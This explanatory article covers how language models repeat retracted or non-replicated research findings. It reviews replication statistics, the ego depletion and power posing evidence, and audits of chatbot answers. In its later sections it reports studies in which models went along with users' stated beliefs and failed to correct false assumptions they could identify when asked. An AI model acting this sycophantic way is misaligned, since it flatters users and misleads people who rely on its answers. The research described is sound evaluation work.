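# Language models repeating findings that failed to replicate or were retracted

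## Failed replications, retractions and what a language model learns from text

McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT listed a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant study but did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text from patterns learned from an enormous training corpus, which includes journal articles, textbooks, news stories and blogs. For some of the findings in the corpus, other researchers have since repeated the study and not got the same result, or the journal has withdrawn the paper. The original claim usually stays in print in either case, so a model can learn it and repeat it. Whether repeating it is a mistake depends on whether the finding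 failed to replicate or was retracted.

### Replication

A replication tests an earlier finding on newly collected data, and it fails if it does not find the original effect. In *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the Center for Open Science explains two related checks that use the original data. A reproduction repeats the same analysis, and a robustness test runs other reasonable analyses. Neither is much use for detecting a fluke. If the people in a study differed by chance, that difference is in the data and will reappear whenever someone repeats the analysis correctly, so only new evidence can expose it.

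A failed replication is evidence against a finding, but it doesn't prove the finding false. The new study may have missed a real effect through sampling error (a false negative), or the researchers may have made a mistake in carrying it out. The two studies may also differ in a way that nobody thought important. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus matter to the original claim, and researchers can get that wrong. A successful replication doesn't prove a finding true either, since the two studies may agree because they share a faulty measure.

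Tyner and colleagues also give recent figures on how often replications fail. Their *Nature* paper is part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. SCORE also had machines predict which claims would replicate, without consistent success. Tyner's team tried to replicate 274 positive claims, meaning claims that an effect or association exists, from 164 social and behavioural science papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018.

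The most common criterion of success is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that criterion, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers supplied several claims, and counting each paper once lowers the rate to 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). Replications found no significant effect for another 40.4% of papers, and a significant effect with an opposing pattern for 9.7%. The rate for the 58 psychology papers was 49.0%. SCORE's use of "replication" is a little broader than the definition above, because it includes tests on existing data that the original study had not used. The rate for the 98 papers with newly collected data was 47.8%.

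"About half" is therefore a fair summary, but the figure depends on the criterion used. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, and the replication rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new evidence and testing whether the combined data still show an effect. This test is lenient because the original result counts towards its own confirmation. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect falls inside the replication's confidence interval, so a replication that finds a real but much smaller effect counts as a failure.

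Effects were usually much smaller in the replications. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Smaller effects also make individual failures harder to interpret. The replications had a median statistical power, or probability of detecting a real effect, of 99.6% for effects of the size originally published. But published effects tend to be too large, partly because journals favour significant results, which are more likely to be overestimates. If the true correlation is only 0.10, a study with 545 observations (the median replication sample) will miss it about one time in three at the usual significance threshold. Some of SCORE's failures are probably small real effects, though a correlation of 0.10 is a much weaker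 claim than the original paper made.

The SCORE rate, then, is not the share of social science that is false. It also covers only studies that appeared in relatively prominent journals and that the team had the money, equipment and willing researchers to attempt.

### Retraction, correction and expression of concern

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper because of error, misconduct, duplication or a breach of ethics. Journals usually leave the paper available but mark it as retracted.

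Whether a retraction casts doubt on a finding depends on the reason for it. According to Retraction Watch's *First retraction appears for embattled food researcher Brian Wansink*, the journal withdrew the 2002 soy article because it overlapped too heavily with an article from 2000. That earlier article, *How Soy Labeling Influences Preference And Taste* by Wansink, Park and colleagues, had already reported that people who saw soy on the package found the food grainier and less flavourful than people who ate the same food without the label. The duplication is no reason to doubt this result, though the data problems that came to light elsewhere in Wansink's work may be. Similarly, a sound study's findings remain sound if a journal retracts it because the researchers never obtained ethical approval.

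McIntosh and Agrawal also found that ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper on TIGIT, a molecule involved in regulating the immune response, which the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* retracted in July 2024 because it contained falsified data. The paper therefore no longer supports its claim, though other evidence might still show that the claim is true.

People often confuse two milder notices with retraction. A correction fixes a specific error in a paper that otherwise stands. An expression of concern warns readers that a paper may be unreliable, typically while the journal or the authors are still working out how serious the problem is. *Science* issued one for a 2024 article that found talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. The authors had found inconsistencies in their dataset, but according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that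 found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, they maintain that a reanalysis upholds the findings. It is a mistake to call that paper retracted or to cite it without mentioning the expression of concern.

The main public record of retractions is the Retraction Watch Database, which the blog Retraction Watch started and which anyone can download. It held over 68,000 retractions in November 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*. Such totals need a little care because some entries are corrections, expressions of concern or papers that journals have reinstated, as The Scientist noted when the figure was about 64,000 articles. The number has grown quickly, and journals retracted more than 10,000 articles in 2023 alone, a record at the time, according to a guide for researchers from TUHH (2026), the technical university in Hamburg.

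Retraction is rare. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, and an annual rate that passed 0.2% in 2022. SCORE found a replication failure rate of about half, so the great majority of findings that would fail a replication are in papers no journal has retracted. (The two figures cover different fields, but the gap between them is too wide for that to change the conclusion.) A retracted paper carries a notice and usually a word in its title, and a computer can look up the retraction. A failed replication is a separate article, often published years later in another journal, and the original paper usually carries no mark of it. A chatbot that checked every reference against the Retraction Watch Database would still repeat most findings that have failed to replicate.

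From here on, a finding's "status" means the public record of whether anyone has replicated it, failed to replicate it, or corrected or retracted the paper.

### How a language model learns, and how it looks things up

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model is trained to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The penalty for each word in the text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, and training reduces the sum of these penalties over trillions of words.

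Suppose that the same opening words about some treatment appear in 100 training documents, followed by "works" in 90 and "fails" in 10. If the model gives "works" the probability p and "fails" the rest, its total penalty is −90 log p − 10 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the treatment works, which document is the most recent, or whether the 10 are careful replications and the 90 are magazine articles.

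Models are usually said to repeat overturned findings because more is written about the original findings than about their refutations, so training favours the originals. The arithmetic makes this explanation plausible but does not establish it, because a real model does more than count how often each continuation follows an opening. The same opening rarely appears a hundred times in the training data, and the model applies what it learns from one context to similar ones. A question in the style of a sceptical review may elicit criticism of a finding even when praise for it is much more common in the data.

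Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own attempts by people or other models. This material is much smaller than the pretraining corpus, and little of it is likely to concern any particular study, but it can change general behavior, such as how readily the assistant adds a caveat or agrees with the user. A model may therefore have learned about a failed replication in pretraining and still leave it out of an answer, because post-training did not encourage such remarks.

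Neither stage gives the model information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Of the TIGIT paper's 529 citations, for example, McIntosh and Agrawal count 60 that came after the retraction in July 2024. A model with a cutoff early that year could have been trained on the paper and more than 400 articles citing it, but on nothing about the retraction. Training text from the last months before a cutoff is often sparse too. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, allowed for this by testing three models only on papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that each model's training text included news of the retractions. Even that may not be enough. *Can Scientific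 Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small open model, answers confidently without taking proper account of what happened to a claim after publication.

Retrieval lets a model use documents published after its training cutoff. The system turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents from the web or a database of papers, and gives the model their text along with the question. The model then writes its answer from that text and what it learned in training. Many chatbots now do this, as do tools built for literature searches.

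A tool with retrieval can in principle report a retraction from yesterday. But the search may fetch an old copy of the paper or a database record without the word "retracted", and the model may ignore the word even when it is there. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes tests in which a search tool called Undermind mentioned a retraction when the title in its records included the word, and missed one when the title did not. An error by such a tool therefore reveals little about what the underlying model learned in training, which has to be tested with search switched off.

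### Five behaviours that studies tend to run together

A chatbot can get a retracted paper wrong in at least five ways. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates several of them. For each of 15 retracted articles, they asked every tool to give an overview of publications on the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the article identified by its title and authors, state whether it had been retracted, and give the reason.

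When a tool cites a paper, it chooses the paper and offers it as a source, as ChatGPT did with the soy study. The user may never have heard of the paper. A tool can avoid citing retracted papers simply by choosing others, even if it has no information about retractions. Labenbacher and colleagues therefore added a comparison group of unretracted articles to see how often the tools would turn up a given paper at all.

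Summarising a paper without a warning is a different failure, because the user has already chosen the paper. The summary may be accurate, but it leaves out that the journal retracted the article or that others failed to replicate the finding, which the user should be told without having to ask.

A model endorses a finding when it states, in reply to a question, that the finding is true or well supported, even if nobody mentions the paper. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* reports a test in which researchers extracted 61 claims from retracted articles and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. Answering such questions is closest to what most people want from a chatbot, and it is the hardest behaviour to score. A "yes" is not automatically wrong, since a claim from a paper withdrawn for duplication may well be true.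 Findings that failed to replicate are even harder to score, because specialists may still disagree about them. A fair marking scheme has to measure how well the model's confidence fits the evidence.

Models can also fail to recognise a paper's status when asked about it directly. Thelwall gave models a title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted, yes or no. The answers are easy to mark, but the question itself suggests a possibility that an ordinary user would not have thought of. A model that fails even with this hint is unlikely to warn users unprompted.

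The last behaviour is failing to mention a paper's status unprompted, even though the model gives it correctly when asked. To detect this, a researcher has to ask the same model two questions about the same paper, one that mentions retraction and one that does not, and compare the answers. Tay came close to this test with PDF files. He uploaded a retracted article with "RETRACTED" stamped in large letters across the page and asked for a summary. Neither OpenAI's o3 nor Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both leading models in 2025, gave a warning. He found that they tended to miss the stamp unless he asked outright whether the paper had been retracted. The information seems to have been available but unused, though o3 could also search the web, so a correct answer to the direct question might have come from there instead of the page.

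Thelwall points out that the distinction has practical consequences. A better prompt or an automatic follow-up question might bring out information a model already has, but a model that lacks the information needs retrieval or new training. A single score does not separate these two cases. The main measure that Labenbacher and colleagues report is the number of articles for which a tool got all five answers right. On that measure, a tool that recommends a retracted trial to a doctor scores no worse than one that leaves the trial out, correctly says the journal retracted it, and gets only the reason wrong.

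## What is known about ego depletion and power posing

Graders have to work out the right answer before they can mark what a model says about a finding that failed to replicate. Ego depletion and power posing are two of the best-known such findings. No journal has retracted either founding paper, and in both cases one of the original researchers still argues that the effect is real.

### The original case for ego depletion

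Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using self-control on one task makes people do worse on the next task that needs it. Roy Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice published the founding experiments in 1998. In the most famous one, people sat in front of freshly baked chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Some could eat the cookies, while others had to resist them and eat radishes. Everyone then worked on unsolvable geometric puzzles, and the radish eaters gave up much sooner.

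Baumeister's team also invented a task that matters more for the later dispute. According to Dang (2016), a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, the depletion group crossed out every letter "e" on a page until this became a habit, then had to override the habit by following a more complicated rule. The control group kept crossing out every "e".

Many laboratories reported similar results. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) write in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that their earlier meta-analysis of the published studies put the effect at d = 0.62. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.62 means that a randomly chosen depleted person does worse than a randomly chosen undepleted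 one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

But the published studies of ego depletion may not be a fair sample. In 2015 Evan Carter and colleagues looked for small-study bias, which arises when small studies are published mainly if chance has made their results large. They found a lot of it, and after they corrected for it, the effect was close to zero.

*Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?*, a later analysis by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on Replication Index, examined 1,818 test results from 166 articles on ego depletion. His method, z-curve, uses the strength of the significant results to estimate how often such tests would be significant if researchers reported all of them. The estimate was 13%, but 69% of the reported results were significant, which is strong evidence of selective reporting. It is much weaker evidence of how many findings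 are false. Schimmack estimates that up to 34% of the significant results are false, with a confidence interval from 18% to 84%.

Baumeister rejects this line of criticism in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay from late 2025 or after. He argues that if the hundreds of positive findings were luck, just as many studies should show people performing better when depleted, and almost none do. That would follow if researchers published whatever they found. If they mostly publish results that fit the theory, lucky results in the other direction mostly go unpublished, and the literature would be one-sided whether or not the effect is real.

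### The 2016 replication and the manipulation-failure reply

Committing to publish a study before its results are known avoids publication bias. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) did this in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. They found an effect of d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, although all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect. Only three laboratories got a result distinguishable from zero, and one of those was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

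Baumeister and Vohs, who defend the theory, replied in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (2016) that the experiment had not depleted anyone. The organisers had wanted a computerised task that would work in any language, which ruled out all the procedures Baumeister suggested. In the task they chose, participants saw a series of words and had to press a button if a word contained an "e" that was not next to another vowel. They had not first spent several minutes responding to every "e", so they had no habit to override. Participants found the task frustrating, but they did not report the fatigue that usually goes with depletion.

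Hagger and Chatzisarantis answered that people working under time pressure do feel an urge to respond to any "e", and that earlier depletion studies had also left out the habit phase. They had some sympathy with the objection, though. They thought ego depletion was real and resembled mental fatigue, but doubted that the usual short laboratory experiment was a good way to produce it.

The reply is reasonable in principle, because an experiment that fails to deplete people cannot show what depletion does. But it needs a measure of depletion other than the drop in performance the theory predicts. Without one, a defender can explain away any null result by saying the participants were not depleted.

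Dang reanalyzed the replication's data and found that people in the depletion condition who said the first task had taken more effort did worse on the second. There was no such pattern in the control condition. This fits the theory, but effort was not randomly assigned. People who struggled with the harder rule may be slower at tasks of this kind, and the control task may have been too easy to reveal the difference. Baumeister and Vohs, who defend the theory, slightly misreport the result as showing that people who reported more fatigue did worse. Dang found the pattern for effort but no significant one for fatigue.

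### The replication that the theory's defenders designed

Baumeister and Vohs ended their reply by promising a large replication with well-tested procedures. Kathleen Vohs led it, and it was published as Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, and 36 laboratories ran them with 3,531 participants. In 20 laboratories, participants did the letter task on paper, including the habit phase, and then tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace. In the other 16, participants spent five minutes writing about a recent trip, and the depletion group had to avoid words containing A or N. Both groups then answered questions that call for careful guessing, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

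The team found an effect of d = 0.06 (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.14) in the analysis it had committed to in advance. Even the upper end of that interval is less than a quarter of the 0.62 from the older literature. The data were also 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.30.

The exclusion rules, also fixed in advance, removed 30% of the participants. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains that an editor made one multi-laboratory team, apparently this one, bury its successful result in a supplementary file. The details are in the supplement, but Vohs and colleagues give the figure in the abstract. They correctly label the result exploratory, since nobody had planned the analysis, and an effect of 0.08 is very small.

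This study is also much harder to dismiss as a failure to deplete people. The depletion groups rated their first task as far more effortful (d = 1.64) and somewhat more fatiguing (d = 0.24). The writing task produced by far the largest difference in effort (3.09), but its effect on the questions that followed was 0.01. In 2016 Baumeister and Vohs had named this task as one that does deplete people, because writers have to override a lifelong habit of using every letter. There was slightly more evidence of depletion with the letter task, where the depletion group gave up on the figures about 27 seconds sooner, out of roughly 17 minutes. But the planned measure, which combined time with number of attempts, showed no significant effect.

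Defenders of ego depletion could still argue that the effect depends on fatigue. Vohs and colleagues found a larger depletion effect among participants who said the first task had tired them, but no such pattern for effort. Dang had found the reverse. Both analyses were exploratory and their results conflict, so they don't give the theory much support.

### Baumeister's recent case

In his essay, Baumeister argues that ego depletion is among the best-replicated findings in social psychology. He points to hundreds of positive studies, some of them preregistered (with the methods and analysis fixed in advance), and to evidence from outside the laboratory, such as health workers washing their hands less as a shift goes on. The number of studies is weak evidence, given the selective reporting. The workplace observations are relevant but could reflect ordinary tiredness or time pressure.

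His best evidence is the multi-laboratory record, which he counts as two complete successes and two partial ones. One of the complete successes appears to be a 2021 study by Junhua Dang and colleagues with 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants. In *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, Miyake and Carruth (2023) report that the study's effect size was only 0.10 and that a new experiment would need more than 3,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

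The more impressive study, *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), tested 2,078 people in 14 samples around the world. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that required them to look away from a target that suddenly appeared, then took a test of holding back responses. The effect was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied across samples. By the usual benchmarks (0.2 is small and 0.5 medium), this is between small and medium, though Baumeister calls it medium to large. It is several times larger than anything the earlier multi-laboratory studies found.

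Researchers still disagree about whether this is the same phenomenon. The first task lasted 5 or 15 minutes in the 2021 replication by Vohs's team, but half an hour or more in the new procedure. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, quoted by a reader beneath Baumeister's essay, says the new procedure looks more like the way researchers produce fatigue in the laboratory. Few people doubted that long, demanding mental work makes people worse at more of it, but the theory became famous for the stronger claim that a brief act of willpower, such as refusing a cookie, leaves measurably less for whatever comes next. Baumeister no longer thinks that willpower simply runs out. Because depleted people do well again when offered a good incentive, he now thinks they are conserving energy.

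A good answer about ego depletion would say that large replications found little or no effect from brief self-control tasks, that a 2025 study using a much longer task found a moderate effect, and that researchers disagree about whether this result is enough to support the theory. A model whose knowledge cutoff came before October 2025 can't know about the new study without retrieval. A fair marker would not penalise it for the omission, but the model should still avoid claiming that the question is settled.

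### What failed to replicate in power posing, and what did not

Power posing presents a different difficulty, because the name covers several claims, some of which have held up much better than others. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap published the original study in 2010. Cuddy reports in *The State of the Science* that 42 people held either expansive poses, which take up space, or contractive ones, for one minute each. The expansive group felt more powerful and took more risks in a gambling task than the contractive group. Their testosterone rose and their cortisol, a stress hormone, fell. Cuddy later said in a TED talk that power poses could change the outcomes of viewers' lives. The talk had 25 million views by May 2015.

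In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues published a replication with a much larger sample. Expansive poses again made people feel more powerful, but had no effect on risk-taking or hormones. In *Power Posing* (2015), Simmons and Simonsohn, two specialists in research methods, asked whether the replication was precise enough to count against the original. For risk-taking, the largest effect compatible with the new data was d = 0.06. With about 21 people in each group, the original study had a 5.6% chance of detecting an effect of that size, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive if there were no effect. They concluded that the replication did count against the original, for both risk-taking and hormones.

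Simmons and Simonsohn also examined 33 studies that the original authors had cited in their defence, using p-curve, a method that analyses only significant results. When an effect is real, very small p-values should be more common than values just under 0.05. When there is no effect, all p-values below 0.05 are equally likely. The curve for the 33 studies was roughly flat, which suggests either no effect or one too small for those studies to detect. A separate curve for felt power, based on only seven results, suggested a real effect but was not conclusive. Cuddy and two colleagues replied in 2018 with a p-curve of 55 studies, which they read as clear evidence that posture has effects. A p-curve can only assess the results included in it, and combining feelings with behaviour or hormones makes a single overall result hard to interpret.

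In September 2016, Carney posted a statement on her website that she no longer believed "power pose effects are real", and advised other researchers to stop studying them. The statement contained no new data, though people often cite it as settling the question. The following year she co-authored a paper acknowledging that a meta-analysis of six preregistered studies had found a reliable effect on felt power. Cuddy presents the two positions as contradictory, but they may not be, since Carney could accept that people report feeling more powerful and still doubt that the pose does anything else.

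The largest meta-analysis, which Robert Körner and colleagues published in 2022, covers 88 studies and 9,779 participants and supports an effect on felt power and other self-reports. Lakens (2026), in *Evaluating Dr. Cuddy's Claim that the Debunking of Power Posing is a Myth*, takes g = 0.37 for felt power from the team's online tool (g is d with a small correction for sample size). This effect is modest, and some of it may come from participants guessing what the researcher hopes to hear. Körner's team found larger effects on self-reports in studies where each person tried more than one posture and in studies that did not disguise their purpose, both of which make guessing easier.

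According to Cuddy's own summary of a 2022 meta-analysis by Emma Elkjær and colleagues, the difference between expansive and contractive postures seemed to come more from the contractive ones when each was compared with neutral postures. If so, hunching makes people feel worse, and there is less reason to think that standing like Wonder Woman makes them feel better than sitting normally.

### Cuddy's defence and the 2026 criticism

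Cuddy accepts that four studies failed to replicate the 2010 paper's hormone results, and that nine experiments failed to find its effect on gambling. She says commercial laboratories were getting very different hormone concentrations from the same saliva samples, so neither the original finding nor the failed replications can be trusted. She concludes that there isn't enough evidence to make any claim about hormones.

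She argues that gambling was too narrow a test of behaviour. In her view, expansive postures encourage people to approach challenges instead of avoiding them, and she lists studies that found such effects on decisions, pain tolerance and creativity. She also reports that Körner's and Elkjær's meta-analyses both found effects on behaviour.

Lakens, a psychologist who specialises in research methods, checked the sources in a version of this defence that Cuddy posted on LinkedIn. One of them, a 2020 article on posture and creative thinking, does not appear to exist. The journal has a different article on the pages given in the reference, and Lakens suspects that an AI tool generated the reference. *The State of the Science* includes the same reference.

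He found that Cuddy had misdescribed other studies. She cites a 2024 experiment as partial support for an effect on risk-taking, but the experiment found no difference between the poses. It did find a link between changes in cortisol and risk-taking in one group, but the pose had not changed cortisol, so that link is not an effect of posing. Cuddy also counts a 2025 study of brain activity among the encouraging results, but it found a difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

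Lakens's neatest example comes from a study of 108 German schoolchildren. Children who held expansive poses for a minute described a better relationship with their teacher than children who held contractive ones. They had known the teacher for months and had not spoken to the teacher between posing and answering, so the pose cannot have improved the relationship. Lakens concludes that the children were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. That doesn't quite follow, because a child in a better mood might honestly describe the same relationship more warmly. The study still shows why a change in what people report is weak evidence that anything else has changed.

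Lakens's wider complaint is about sample size. Detecting an effect as large as the one on felt power would take about 184 participants in a simple two-group experiment, and effects on behaviour are probably smaller. According to Lakens, none of the studies Cuddy cites comes close to that number, and most of their significant results come from exploratory analyses. A list of small studies with mixed results can't establish that posture affects behaviour, though Lakens hasn't shown that it never does. A meta-analysis that pools these studies will be biased by their selective reporting unless it manages to correct for it.

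### Marking an answer about a contested finding

An answer about a finding like these should say which of the original claims it is discussing and what the largest and best-controlled tests found. Its confidence should match that evidence, and where specialists still disagree it should mention the disagreement without treating both sides as equally well supported. None of this requires a long answer, or any names or effect sizes. A good reply to the question "Does power posing work?" might read:

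Power posing works only in a limited way. People say they feel somewhat more powerful after holding an open posture than after a hunched one, though some may be saying what they think the researcher expects. A small 2010 study reported that power poses change hormone levels and increase risk-taking, but larger studies did not find those effects. Evidence that posing changes behavior is weak and disputed, so it is not a reliable way to improve a job interview.

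The most obvious way to get it wrong is to repeat the original claims:

> Yes. Research by Amy Cuddy and her colleagues shows that holding a power pose for two minutes raises testosterone, lowers cortisol and makes you more confident and willing to take risks. You could try it before your next interview.

This accurately reports what the researchers published in 2010, and the confidence claim has some support. But it endorses the hormone claim, which Cuddy herself no longer makes, and an effect on risk-taking that repeatedly failed to replicate.

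It is also possible to go wrong in the other direction:

> No. Power posing has been completely debunked. Replications found no effect, and even the lead author has admitted that it isn't real.

Ranehill and colleagues and the pooled preregistered studies did find an effect on felt power. The remark about Carney is fair but omits the paper she co-authored a year later. This answer is still closer to the evidence than the previous one on the claims that made power posing famous, and it would do less harm to someone preparing for an interview. It would get full marks on a test that checks only whether a model mentions the failed replications. Such a test would not distinguish a model that has weighed the evidence from one that has learned to call the finding debunked.

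## Whether models endorse findings that failed to replicate

No published audit appears to have checked recent models' answers about ego depletion, power posing, social priming and stereotype threat against the replication record, so it is unknown how often current models endorse such findings. (Social priming is the claim that brief exposure to an idea changes people's behaviour without their noticing. Stereotype threat is the claim that worrying about confirming a bad stereotype lowers people's test scores.) The existing evidence is indirect and consists of a few answers from models more than three years old and two 2025 studies that tested popular myths instead of published findings.

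### Answers from older models

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. Nineteen are about psychology, and several of those name work that failed to replicate, including ego depletion, power posing and Daryl Bem's experiments on sensing the future. Another concerns John Bargh's elderly priming study, in which students who had read words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used these questions to test a way of making models more truthful by altering their internal activity. In the answers they print, the unmodified model endorses findings like these.

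*Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024), which tests a similar method, includes two answers from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. When asked what fundamental principle of psychology Amy Cuddy's experiments had established, the model answered that people can influence their own emotions and behaviour by adopting certain body language. When asked which law Bargh's study had "conclusively established", it named a "law of priming".

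These questions are a poor test of whether a model has learned about the failed replications. Each assumes that the study established something fundamental, which a single experiment rarely does. "None" would be the best answer about Bargh's study even if every replication had succeeded. After the researchers altered its internal activity, Llama 2-Chat replied that Cuddy's experiments "did not establish any fundamental principles of human psychology", which is true of them and of most good experiments.

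Overall scores on TruthfulQA don't show whether a model endorses these findings either. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a later benchmark, describes TruthfulQA as one of the most cited tests of factuality and puts GPT-4 at 60% on one multiple-choice version. But a model could get all 19 psychology questions wrong and still score almost 98%. The questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so a newer model may have learned them in training.

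### Popular myths

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements from a 2009 book about popular misconceptions, such as that we use only 10% of our brains or that handwriting reveals personality. The models had to answer "True" or "False" and then explain. The researchers treated every statement as false, so a model's rate of "myth belief" is the share of the 50 it called true. They recorded unclear answers as mixed.

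When the prompt contained only the statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each called 8% of the myths true, Llama 3.3 called 22% true, and GPT-4o 24%. Koopman and Zuccon compare these rates with two from a study of psychology students, 63% and 51%. An earlier study of 829 people found a rate of 43%. The size of the gap therefore depends on which people are surveyed, but all four models had lower rates than any of these groups.

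Eight per cent of 50 statements is only four, and some of the 50 are debatable. One is that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm. Another is that intelligence tests are biased against certain groups, which may be true or false depending on what "biased" means. Some of the "errors" may therefore be defensible answers, and the best models may have made hardly any clear mistakes.

Models also generally accepted the most myths when the statement followed "I truly believe", and the fewest when it followed "I'm very sceptical of". Koopman and Zuccon give percentages only for the plain wording, so they don't report the size of the shift. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a similar weakness in a study of questions about films. Chatbots that would normally say a scene wasn't in a film sometimes agreed that it was, and even described it, after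 a nudge from the user. The five chatbots in that study differed in how easily they were swayed.

Koopman and Zuccon then searched a general collection of web pages for each myth and gave each model the single passage that matched it best. This usually helped, and it reduced the effect of the user's stated belief. Llama 4 no longer accepted any of the myths, but Gemini accepted five, up from four.

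In the last test, the researchers had a model write the passage. One version explained why the statement was a myth. For the other, they told the model to argue that the statement was true and to leave out any sign that it might be false. The table gives the percentage of myths that each model then called true.

| Model | No passage | Passage against the myth | Passage supporting the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
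| Llama 3.3 | 22 | 0 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 0 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 8 | 41 |
| Llama 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Gemini rejected 46 of the 50 myths from memory but accepted about half of them after being given a single one-sided passage. A chatbot that searches the web for ego depletion and finds only an early positive study is in a similar position. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt told the model to answer "given the following information", and some models may have taken this as a request to report what the passage said. The passages had almost no effect on Llama 4. Mixed answers also became more common, and many said the claim might be true but had no scientific evidence behind it.

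### False assumptions inside practical requests

People seldom ask a chatbot whether a claim is true, and more often assume it is when asking for help with something else. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would object to such assumptions. They used 20 neuromyths, which are misconceptions about the brain and learning that are common among teachers. The best known is that pupils learn better when taught in their preferred "learning style", such as pictures or speech.

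For each myth, the researchers first asked whether the statement was correct. They then wrote a request, with help from working teachers, that assumed the myth was true. For learning styles, a teacher wants to raise the achievement of "my visual learners" and asks for ideas for teaching resources. In a third version the teacher also asked for an answer based on scientific evidence, and in a fourth the teacher told the model to correct unsupported assumptions. (One passage in the paper suggests that the fourth version asked for scientific evidence as well.)

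The models were the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini (2.0), along with DeepSeek-V3. Two raters each entered every prompt seven times in a new chat, so each model answered each prompt 14 times. A reply to a practical request counted as correct if it gave any hint that the assumption was wrong. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed to recognize the myth.

| Version of the prompt | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
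|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 27.1 | 25.8 | 26.4 |
| Practical request | 65.0 | 66.4 | 51.1 |
| Practical request, asking for scientific evidence | 55.7 | 64.2 | 35.7 |
| Practical request, with an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions | 24.3 | 21.1 | 13.7 |

The models identified about 74% of the myths when asked about them directly, while teachers in most earlier surveys identified between 40% and 60%. When the myths were embedded in practical requests, the same models failed to correct more than half of them. Asking for scientific evidence made a real difference only with Gemini. Telling the models to correct assumptions brought the error rate slightly below the rate for direct questions, so they must have had the information and mostly failed to provide it unprompted.

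Richter and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what the user seems to believe. The university's press release, Leonhardt (2025), *Myths about the brain*, calls the models "people pleasers". That is plausible, but a model that does its task without checking the reasons behind it would produce the same results. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could compare how models respond to a user who sounds convinced of the myth and to one who mentions it in passing.

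Failing to flag a myth is also less serious than endorsing it. A model can give the teacher of "visual learners" diagrams and videos that would help any pupil, and the only harm is that the teacher keeps believing in learning styles. The harm is greater if a teacher asks which subjects to stop teaching because the pupils have missed a "critical period" and the model supplies a list, but the two replies receive the same score.

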